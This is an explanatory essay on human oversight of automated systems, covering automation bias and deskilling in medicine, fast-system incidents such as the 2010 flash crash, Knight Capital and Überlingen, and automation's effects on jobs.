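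People who leave a machine unused aren't always averse to it. An NHS trial tested an AI stethoscope that helps family doctors detect heart disease. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that it did not significantly raise the number of heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use it consistently. They may have distrusted it or found it inconvenient. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. She didn't think the operators were being irrational. Supervising the automatic system was "very boring but very responsible", and running the plant by hand let them keep the skills they would need in an emergency.

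### Loss of skill

Evidence that AI causes deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, examinations were done with or without it depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

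The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

Other changes might explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the AI's markers. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, though these are so rare that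 the study could have missed a moderate change.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

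| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be a change in behaviour that disappears once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors who give it up would recover, but hospitals that keep it could still find that their doctors perform worse on a day it fails.

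The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had worked for about 17 more months by the last phase and would normally have improved in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase.

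If the Polish result is right, trials may also have overstated how much AI helps in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But if the same doctors worked with and without AI in those trials, and using it made them less careful on days without it, part of that gain may come from worse unaided work.

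Learning with AI from the start may have a different effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. However, the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. Evidence from the rest of medicine is even scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a search for direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' skills, which found only the Polish study.

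### Which remedies work

Organisations have tried or proposed four main ways to help people catch a machine's errors: explaining its answers, asking for the person's opinion first, training people and planting errors. None yet has good evidence of success.

Explaining an AI's output should help people catch an error if the explanation reveals a bad reason. For example, a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women might treat being female as a sign of low risk. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with a deliberately biased AI. It was 63.9% when explanations were added, a difference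 that could be due to chance.

Asking people for their own opinion first failed in the heart-sound study. In the third GPT-4 trial, physicians who gave their opinion first also scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Schlicker and colleagues still see a possible benefit, since doctors who must think through every case may keep their skills for longer. Nobody has shown this yet, and the extra thinking takes time.

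There is little evidence on whether training helps people catch a machine's errors. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to spot its errors. They then worked on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, and for half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. AI-Rx concludes that the course did not prevent automation bias. But all 44 physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Bainbridge had more demanding training in mind, with operators running the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practising on a simulator. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training of this kind, because they get the least practice at work.

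Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether people recognise them. They have not tested whether such drills make anyone more careful. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Occasional drills might avoid this, and would at least measure how many errors a reviewer catches. An organisation needs that figure to judge whether review is worthwhile. Without planted errors, a reviewer would have to check about 2,000 cases from a 99% accurate machine to encounter 20 errors. Even 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who finds 12 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%.

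Changing the machine or the workflow looks more promising than asking people to try harder. The takeover studies found that longer warnings help drivers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from a set of answers proposed by the system. This prevents some bad overrides, but also good ones if the right answer isn't in the set. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because controls that compensate for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to fix.

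Hospitals and developers can also look for faults across many cases, as Schlicker and colleagues recommend. Suppose a hospital checks each of the AI's heart diagnoses against a later ultrasound scan and investigates whenever it finds six or more mistakes in 20 cases. If the AI is still 90% accurate, this will happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If its accuracy has dropped to 60%, the hospital will detect the problem about 87% of the time, whereas most of the physicians in the experiment never noticed a much larger drop. The hospital can't catch a single unusual error this way, though, and by the time it detects a fault, the AI will already have given several patients the wrong diagnosis.

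## Incidents in systems that act faster than people

A fault in a fast machine can do most of its damage before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Official investigators have reconstructed several such failures, some second by second. In the trading cases, people had minutes to act, but nobody had decided in advance when to stop the machine. In the aviation and air defence cases, people had about a minute at most, so the outcome depended heavily on rules and training that others had decided on long before.

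### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, from the US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary. The trouble began with E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

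1. At first other traders bought the contracts. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long.
2. From 2:41 these firms sold contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. Their heavy trading raised the total volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%.
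5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the pause began automatically when a cascade of orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could then enter, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded until an auction had set a new starting price. The exchange's owner, CME Group, reports that the contract rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for most people to work out what is happening but long enough for new orders to arrive. People's role had been to choose the threshold and the length of the pause in advance.

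The fund's staff had 13 minutes to stop their program before the exchange intervened, and the program kept selling until about 2:51. The fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account. A price limit on the program would not have required anyone to react quickly.

In the stock market, handing control back to people made things worse. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices fell too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real and whether their firms could bear the risk. Some staff feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, and many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses left so few buyers and sellers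 that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. They did not cancel sales at half the 2:40 price, because those fell short of the 60% threshold.

The cause is still in dispute. The regulators' 2010 account blamed the fund's sale and the reactions to it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before it. Together, they and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the fund's 75,000. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

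### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to new code that a technician failed to install on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

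From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy.

The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

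The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic cut-off at that limit would have stopped the system almost at once, whereas Knight would still have lost about $50 million if a person had stopped it after five minutes.

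Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had violated the market access rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the SEC's first under that rule. The rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, so the failure was in how Knight had applied it. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and it merged with another trading firm in 2013.

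### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The United States had market-wide breakers during the 2010 flash crash, but the Dow Jones index didn't fall the 10% needed to reach the first threshold. The SEC planned new rules for February 2013, and they took effect that April. According to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025), trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In the flash crash, indices already down over 4% fell a further 5% to 6%, so the new rules would probably have halted trading.

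Individual shares have their own circuit breakers. According to the official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, these block trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

Under these rules, regulators decide in advance how large a fall justifies a stop, so no one has to recognise a crash while it is happening. Afterwards, traders check their data and programs, and exchanges decide which trades to cancel. A market-wide halt also stops buyers and sellers at the same time, which avoids the problem of firms pausing one by one.

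The thresholds can be badly set, though. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that investors rushed to sell before the market reached the second. On the breaker's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme.

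A trading pause cannot remove a good reason to sell. On 15 October 2026, South Korea stopped share trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8%, the ninth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026). Protos' *Nasdaq suffers record $2.3 trillion loss as AI sell-off deepens* describes another halt in November, on a day when the index still closed down 6%. The rebound in 2010 is better evidence that a pause can help when buyers are temporarily scarce, but nobody knows what prices would have done without the pause.

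Some price jumps are too brief for people to intervene. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares, where a jump is a move of more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds. The increase is partly due to a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against a share had to buy it back. On one day in January 2021, American Airlines shares accounted for 444 of the jumps.

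No person could step in during these jumps, but that doesn't mean fast programs cause them. Henrichs and colleagues found that the jumps tended to happen when few orders were waiting in the market, and both people and programs can cancel orders or place one that is too large. Most of the jumps are far too small to trigger a breaker, so trading continues.

### The collision over Überlingen

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The only air traffic controller working at the Zurich centre noticed the conflict too late to keep them the required distance apart. This timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by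 the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: climb. Crew starts to descend | TCAS: descend. Crew obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: descend faster |
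| 13 | | Crew tells the controller it is descending |
| 8 | TCAS: climb faster | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. They collided at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed, TCAS would have separated them. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. When a crew overrides a system that coordinates two aircraft, the decision also affects people on the other aircraft, who can't see it.

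The crew had no clear rule to follow. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that under US regulations pilots were to follow TCAS over a controller, while international regulations did not address the question. BFU found that the various rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the air navigation company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. According to FlightGlobal, BFU concluded that TCAS allows pilots no response to its instruction except to follow it. International rules changed in 2003 to require this unless it would endanger the aircraft. Airbus later offered autopilots that carry out the manoeuvre while the pilots watch.

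Since 2014 many American F-16s have carried an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It doesn't wait for approval, because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious from hard turns. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

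The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system made it wait until almost the last moment to act, so that it would not interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose. Pilots can also override it. Avoiding the ground is simpler than avoiding another aircraft, which can manoeuvre and may be following a controller's instructions. Removing human approval was therefore safer here than it would be in a crowded sky, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm.

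### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two planes.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

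A person approved the launch, but this was a weak safeguard because the crew had little information apart from the computer's classification and had been trained to trust it and act quickly. Automation bias may have contributed, though a crew that believed a missile was coming straight at it also had good reason to fire.

A US Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control and a better picture of the sky. After Überlingen, by contrast, rules were tightened to make pilots follow TCAS. The two cases called for different remedies because TCAS had been right and Patriot had been wrong. Delay also affected them differently. Each second the Tupolev's crew spent following the controller increased the danger. A few more seconds would probably have revealed the mistake to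 the Patriot crew, although waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car has no one on board who can take over, and its remote staff are rarely quick enough to prevent a crash. Waymo, the largest American operator, has remote workers who give a car guidance when its software flags a confusing situation, but the car still drives itself.

Researchers at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires operators to file. The results are good evidence that these cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where Waymo operates, which is mostly in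 cities with mild weather.

The cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would cause only about 0.7 deaths over the distance the cars covered. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have about an even chance of recording no deaths.

In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This all took seconds, leaving remote staff no real chance to intervene. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, partly because the state said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding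 its driverless car service in 2024.

In December 2025, a power cut in the same city knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many asked at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked traffic. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The human check had caused little delay in normal conditions, but demand for it peaked during the power cut, when delays were most disruptive to the city.

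### The argument from competition

So far the machine's owner or a regulator has chosen whether to keep human approval, but an opponent can change that choice. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an AI can prepare a decision almost instantly, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person has to make the decision. If one side lets its machines act without approval and the other doesn't, the slower side may lose. According to the piece, this applies only to certain contests, and people still add value in most defence work, such as planning and intelligence.

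The piece's main example is cyber defence. When someone discloses a flaw in software, attackers try to exploit it before users install a fix. The piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, for the average time between disclosure and the first observed attack. By the tracker's count, the average fell to one year around 2021, to one month in 2025, and to one week and then one day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of one minute by 2028.

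Other sources support the trend but not the exact figures. The security firm Mandiant reported that the average time from the release of a fix to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. The Zero Day Clock's figure was still nearly a year when Mandiant's was about a month. The two use different sets of flaws and different starting points, and both count only exploited flaws, which are a small share of those disclosed.

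The average time from disclosure to attack can also look too short for recent flaws. If attacks came evenly over the two years after disclosure, the true average would be 12 months, but someone who checked after six months would see only the attacks that had already happened, which would average three months. Unless a tracker corrects for this, part of the apparent speed-up will arise because recent flaws have been tracked for less time. The projection of one minute by 2028 deserves even more caution, because it extends a trend that covers only a few years.

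Human approval is also often a small part of the defenders' delay. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. An hour of review would add less than 0.1% to that time. Most organisations would gain far more by installing approved fixes sooner than by skipping review. If attackers start to strike within minutes, an hour's review could determine whether an attack succeeds, but only for defenders who have already removed the other delays.

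Removing checks has its own risks. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers, which received such updates automatically so they could respond to new threats. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company has since released such updates in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. This is somewhat slower but doesn't require a person to approve the update for every computer.

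The competition argument is therefore strongest for actions that are urgent, limited and easy to undo. Disconnecting a laptop that seems infected can do little harm if the program is wrong, but a program that attacks the apparent source of an intrusion might damage a hospital whose computers the real attacker had taken over.

#### Escalation

Fast systems that react to each other can also make a conflict worse before anyone understands what is happening. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this possibility a "flash war", after the flash crash. One country's system might treat an unusual movement as an attack and respond, and the other country's system might respond to that. Both systems could be following their instructions correctly, as the fund's program did in 2010 when it sold faster because others were trading more.

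Markets had protections that wars lack. A single exchange could halt everyone's trading at once, and officials could cancel the worst trades that evening. In a war, no one can order both sides' machines to pause, and a missile strike cannot be undone.

However, no recorded war has started this way, so the evidence is an analogy. Commanders can also give machines narrow permissions, and a system that shoots down incoming missiles over its own ship is much less likely to start an exchange of fire than one that fires back at the launch site. Still, the analogy reveals a weakness in the argument from competition, which covers the disadvantage of being slower than an opponent but omits the danger of both sides acting too fast to stop.

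Two opposing countries may both be safer if they keep human approval for their weapons' attacks, yet each may fear being the only one that does. An agreement would remove that fear only if each country could check the other's compliance, which is difficult because changing a software setting can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. A country might therefore remove human approval because it wrongly believes its opponent has done so.

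### What people still do

People in these systems mostly act before or after the fast decision. They set limits in advance, which requires foresight instead of quick reactions. Knight limited the price of its orders, but the limit did not cover orders received before the market opened, including all 212 that caused the loss. A limit on the total number of shares sent out would have worked whatever the cause. Limits on the amount of harm are generally more robust than limits designed for a particular fault, because nobody has to predict the fault.

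People also authorise a system's use, and this too can become a formality. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the market access rule required. It confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, an error that neither the chief executive nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements noticed. The SEC found that a second technician's check of the new code could have prevented the disaster. That human approval would have been useful and would not have slowed trading.

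Stopping a system is harder, since somebody has to notice the fault, decide that it is serious and know how to shut the machine down. The loss is roughly

loss = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

A written rule for when to stop can cut the middle term to almost nothing, and an automatic cut-off can shorten all three. But stopping may do harm, as when traders withdrew in 2010 or cars blocked streets in San Francisco, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Designers therefore have to decide what the system should do next and whether other systems will still be running.

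People's slowness matters least when they investigate incidents, but they can still draw too narrow a lesson. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after the markets had opened. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send out bad orders. In aviation, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS, according to Albright. The international rule on whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller changed only after Überlingen.

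Incident reports give a poor idea of how often fast systems fail, because nobody writes a long report when one works. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft. That is a low rate per flight, but it doesn't show how many aircraft a slower system would have lost to enemy missiles. Incident reports also leave out human successes. If a trader at another firm had noticed a faulty program in July 2012 and switched it off within a minute, the SEC would have had nothing to investigate.

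Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the 97 e-mails at Knight look like an obvious warning. Staff generally did not read messages of that type, and many of the earlier ones may have been harmless. To find out whether people or machines make better decisions in an emergency, researchers would also need records of near misses and false alarms. Among these cases, Waymo's data come closest to meeting that need because they include the miles driven without a crash.

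## What happens to jobs when tasks are automated

When a machine takes over part of a job, the number of people still employed depends largely on how much more of the product customers want. Suppose 100 people at a firm each spend half their week on a task that a machine now does. If they use the freed time for the rest of their work, each can produce twice as much. With the same machine, the firm then needs 50 people if customers buy the same amount as before, 75 if a lower price leads them to buy 50% more, and 150 if they buy three times as much.

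Machines could also become better than people at everything people do. Economists have two reasons to think people might still have work then, but both depend on conditions that cheaper or better machines could remove.

### Comparative advantage

A person can keep a job next to a machine that is better at every part of it, as long as machine time is scarce. An essay on the economics site Econlib explains this with a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master can wind bobbins faster than his apprentice, but leaves the job to him because winding would take time away from the loom. Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo formalised in 1817.

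In an invented example, a machine takes the master's place, and the work is reading scans and writing letters that explain the results to patients.

| | Scans per hour | Letters per hour | Scans given up to write one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Person | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a hospital has a machine that reads scans ten times as fast as a person and writes letters twice as fast. The machine could read ten scans in the time it takes to write one letter, while the person could read only two in the time they take to write one. If the hospital has more scans than the machine can read, it should keep the machine on scans and have the person write letters. Each hour the person spends on letters saves half an hour of machine time, enough to read 30 scans.

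That half hour also limits the wage, because the hospital won't pay more for an hour of the person's letters than for the machine time that would produce the same letters. Suppose too that each letter is worth $40 to the hospital, so it would never pay more than $120 for three.

| Price of an hour of machine time | Machine's cost per letter | Most the hospital would pay a person per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
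| $600 | $100 | $120 |
| $240 | $40 | $120 |
| $60 | $10 | $30 |
| $6 | $1 | $3 |

Cheaper machines don't hurt the letter writer until machine time falls to $240 an hour. Below that price, the most the writer can earn falls in proportion to the price of machine time. Even in the last row, the writer has a comparative advantage in letters, because neither the writer's speed nor the machine's has changed, but few people would work for $3 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person has something useful to do, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

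The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, applies the same ceiling to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power will grow without limit. In the long run,

wage ≤ A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replicate the person's most demanding work, and A is the extra output that the economy gets from one more unit of computing power.

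In Restrepo's model, more computing power always produces something else that people want, so A settles above zero and wages don't fall towards zero. They would if the table continued, because the table holds the value of a letter fixed while machine time keeps getting cheaper. Total wages in the model also end up at least as high as before AI. If they didn't, some workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working in the old way.

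Restrepo acknowledges that this reassurance fails if people and machines also compete for other scarce resources, such as land. It also applies only to workers as a whole, so workers with certain skills could still lose. Because computing power keeps growing while wages stay under their ceiling, workers' share of national income approaches zero, and most income goes to whoever owns the computers.

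How soon any of this matters depends on how long machine time stays scarce. The Econlib essay predicts that physical limits will help keep it scarce. It calculates that shrinking transistors to the width of an atom would improve chip density only about 140-fold, less than the 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level AI between 2022 and 2024. This comparison is weak because better software can cut the price of an AI's work without any change in chips, and because the 140-fold figure counts shrinkage in only one direction, although chips are laid out in two. The essay's stronger point is that people use more AI as it gets cheaper, which can keep machine time scarce for years.

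### Bottlenecks

The letter example treats each task as valuable by itself, but in many jobs one bad step spoils the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The name comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer.

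Automating some of the steps in making a product can make the remaining human work more valuable. The economist David Autor made this argument in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes at length. Suppose a product needs ten steps, and each goes right 90% of the time. All ten go right only about 35% of the time, and if one worker improves from 90% to 95%, that adds about two percentage points. Now suppose machines take over the other nine steps and get each one right 99.9% of the time. The product then comes out right about 89% of the time, and the same improvement by the remaining worker adds about five points, two and a half times as much as before.

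Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. Suppose a market report needs research and writing, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and the report's quality is the product of the two. If the worker splits the day evenly, the report's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the research at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day writing, and the report's quality rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

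The machine in this example is worse at research than the worker was, but the employer still gains by using it, so automation can start before a machine does a task as well as a person. Automating the research also makes the writing harder to automate, because a machine would now have to match someone who only writes.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating part of a job can raise the worker's income. They also conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. If AI can do 60% of the tasks in a job, but the other 40% are essential and only people can do them, the job might employ as many people as before, at higher pay.

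#### When the bottleneck argument fails

The worker who does the last human step is valuable because the product depends on that step being done well. For the same reason, employers gain most from automating it. If a machine could replace the worker in the earlier example and do the tenth step with 99.9% reliability, the product would come out right 99% of the time instead of 89%.

Restrepo's model divides work into "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production and logistics may be bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. If machines did half of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the machines' half would grow with computing power while the human half stayed about the same size. Because more of one half is worth little without more of the other, firms would shift some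 computing power to the human half. Eventually, in the model, machines do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work.

People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because so many workers are available to do it that wages are too low to justify using computing power instead.

Suppose ten workers each do one step of a process, and machines take over nine of the steps. Pay for the tenth step rises only if people qualified to do it are scarce. If the nine displaced workers can all do it, they will compete for it. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on economic growth, the strength of a bottleneck depends on how well other tasks can substitute for it and how fast workers can move into it. When workers move quickly, the economy benefits, but the scarcity that would have raised pay for the people already doing that work disappears.

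The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a person can do the second of three steps for $4, while an AI would need $6 of computing. If the AI does the first and third steps, using the person for the second requires two handovers, each costing $2 in instructions and checking. That brings the cost of using the person to $8, so the firm gives all three steps to the AI, even though the person is cheaper at the second. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the logic of comparative advantage can fail in this way.

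They also find that better AI brings gains only once it crosses a threshold that makes longer chains of steps worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. A worker could therefore see little change for years and then lose several tasks together.

### Employment so far

Radiology is the best-known test. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. According to the magazine Works in Progress, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average income was about $520,000,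 up 48% since 2015.

These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence of what happens after machines surpass people. Software alone had still not reliably beaten radiologists, and hospitals have been ordering more scans. Interpreting images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, by one count, which limits how much time even perfect software could save. If AI is ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect, those areas will be a better test.

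Customer support is closer to being a job that a machine could mostly do. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company. An AI followed each agent's chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Inexperienced and less skilled agents gained about twice that, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The AI had learned from past conversations, so it probably passed on the best agents' habits to the others.

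The study measured what agents could do, not how many the company would need. If agents solve 15% more problems an hour, they need 13% fewer hours to solve the same number. Demand may not grow enough to fill those hours, because people whose software works have no reason to contact support, however efficient it is. Employers seem to expect this, since customer service workers are among the 15 occupations they expect to shrink most by 2032, according to The National's *The 15 job roles expected to see the biggest losses by 2032* (2026).

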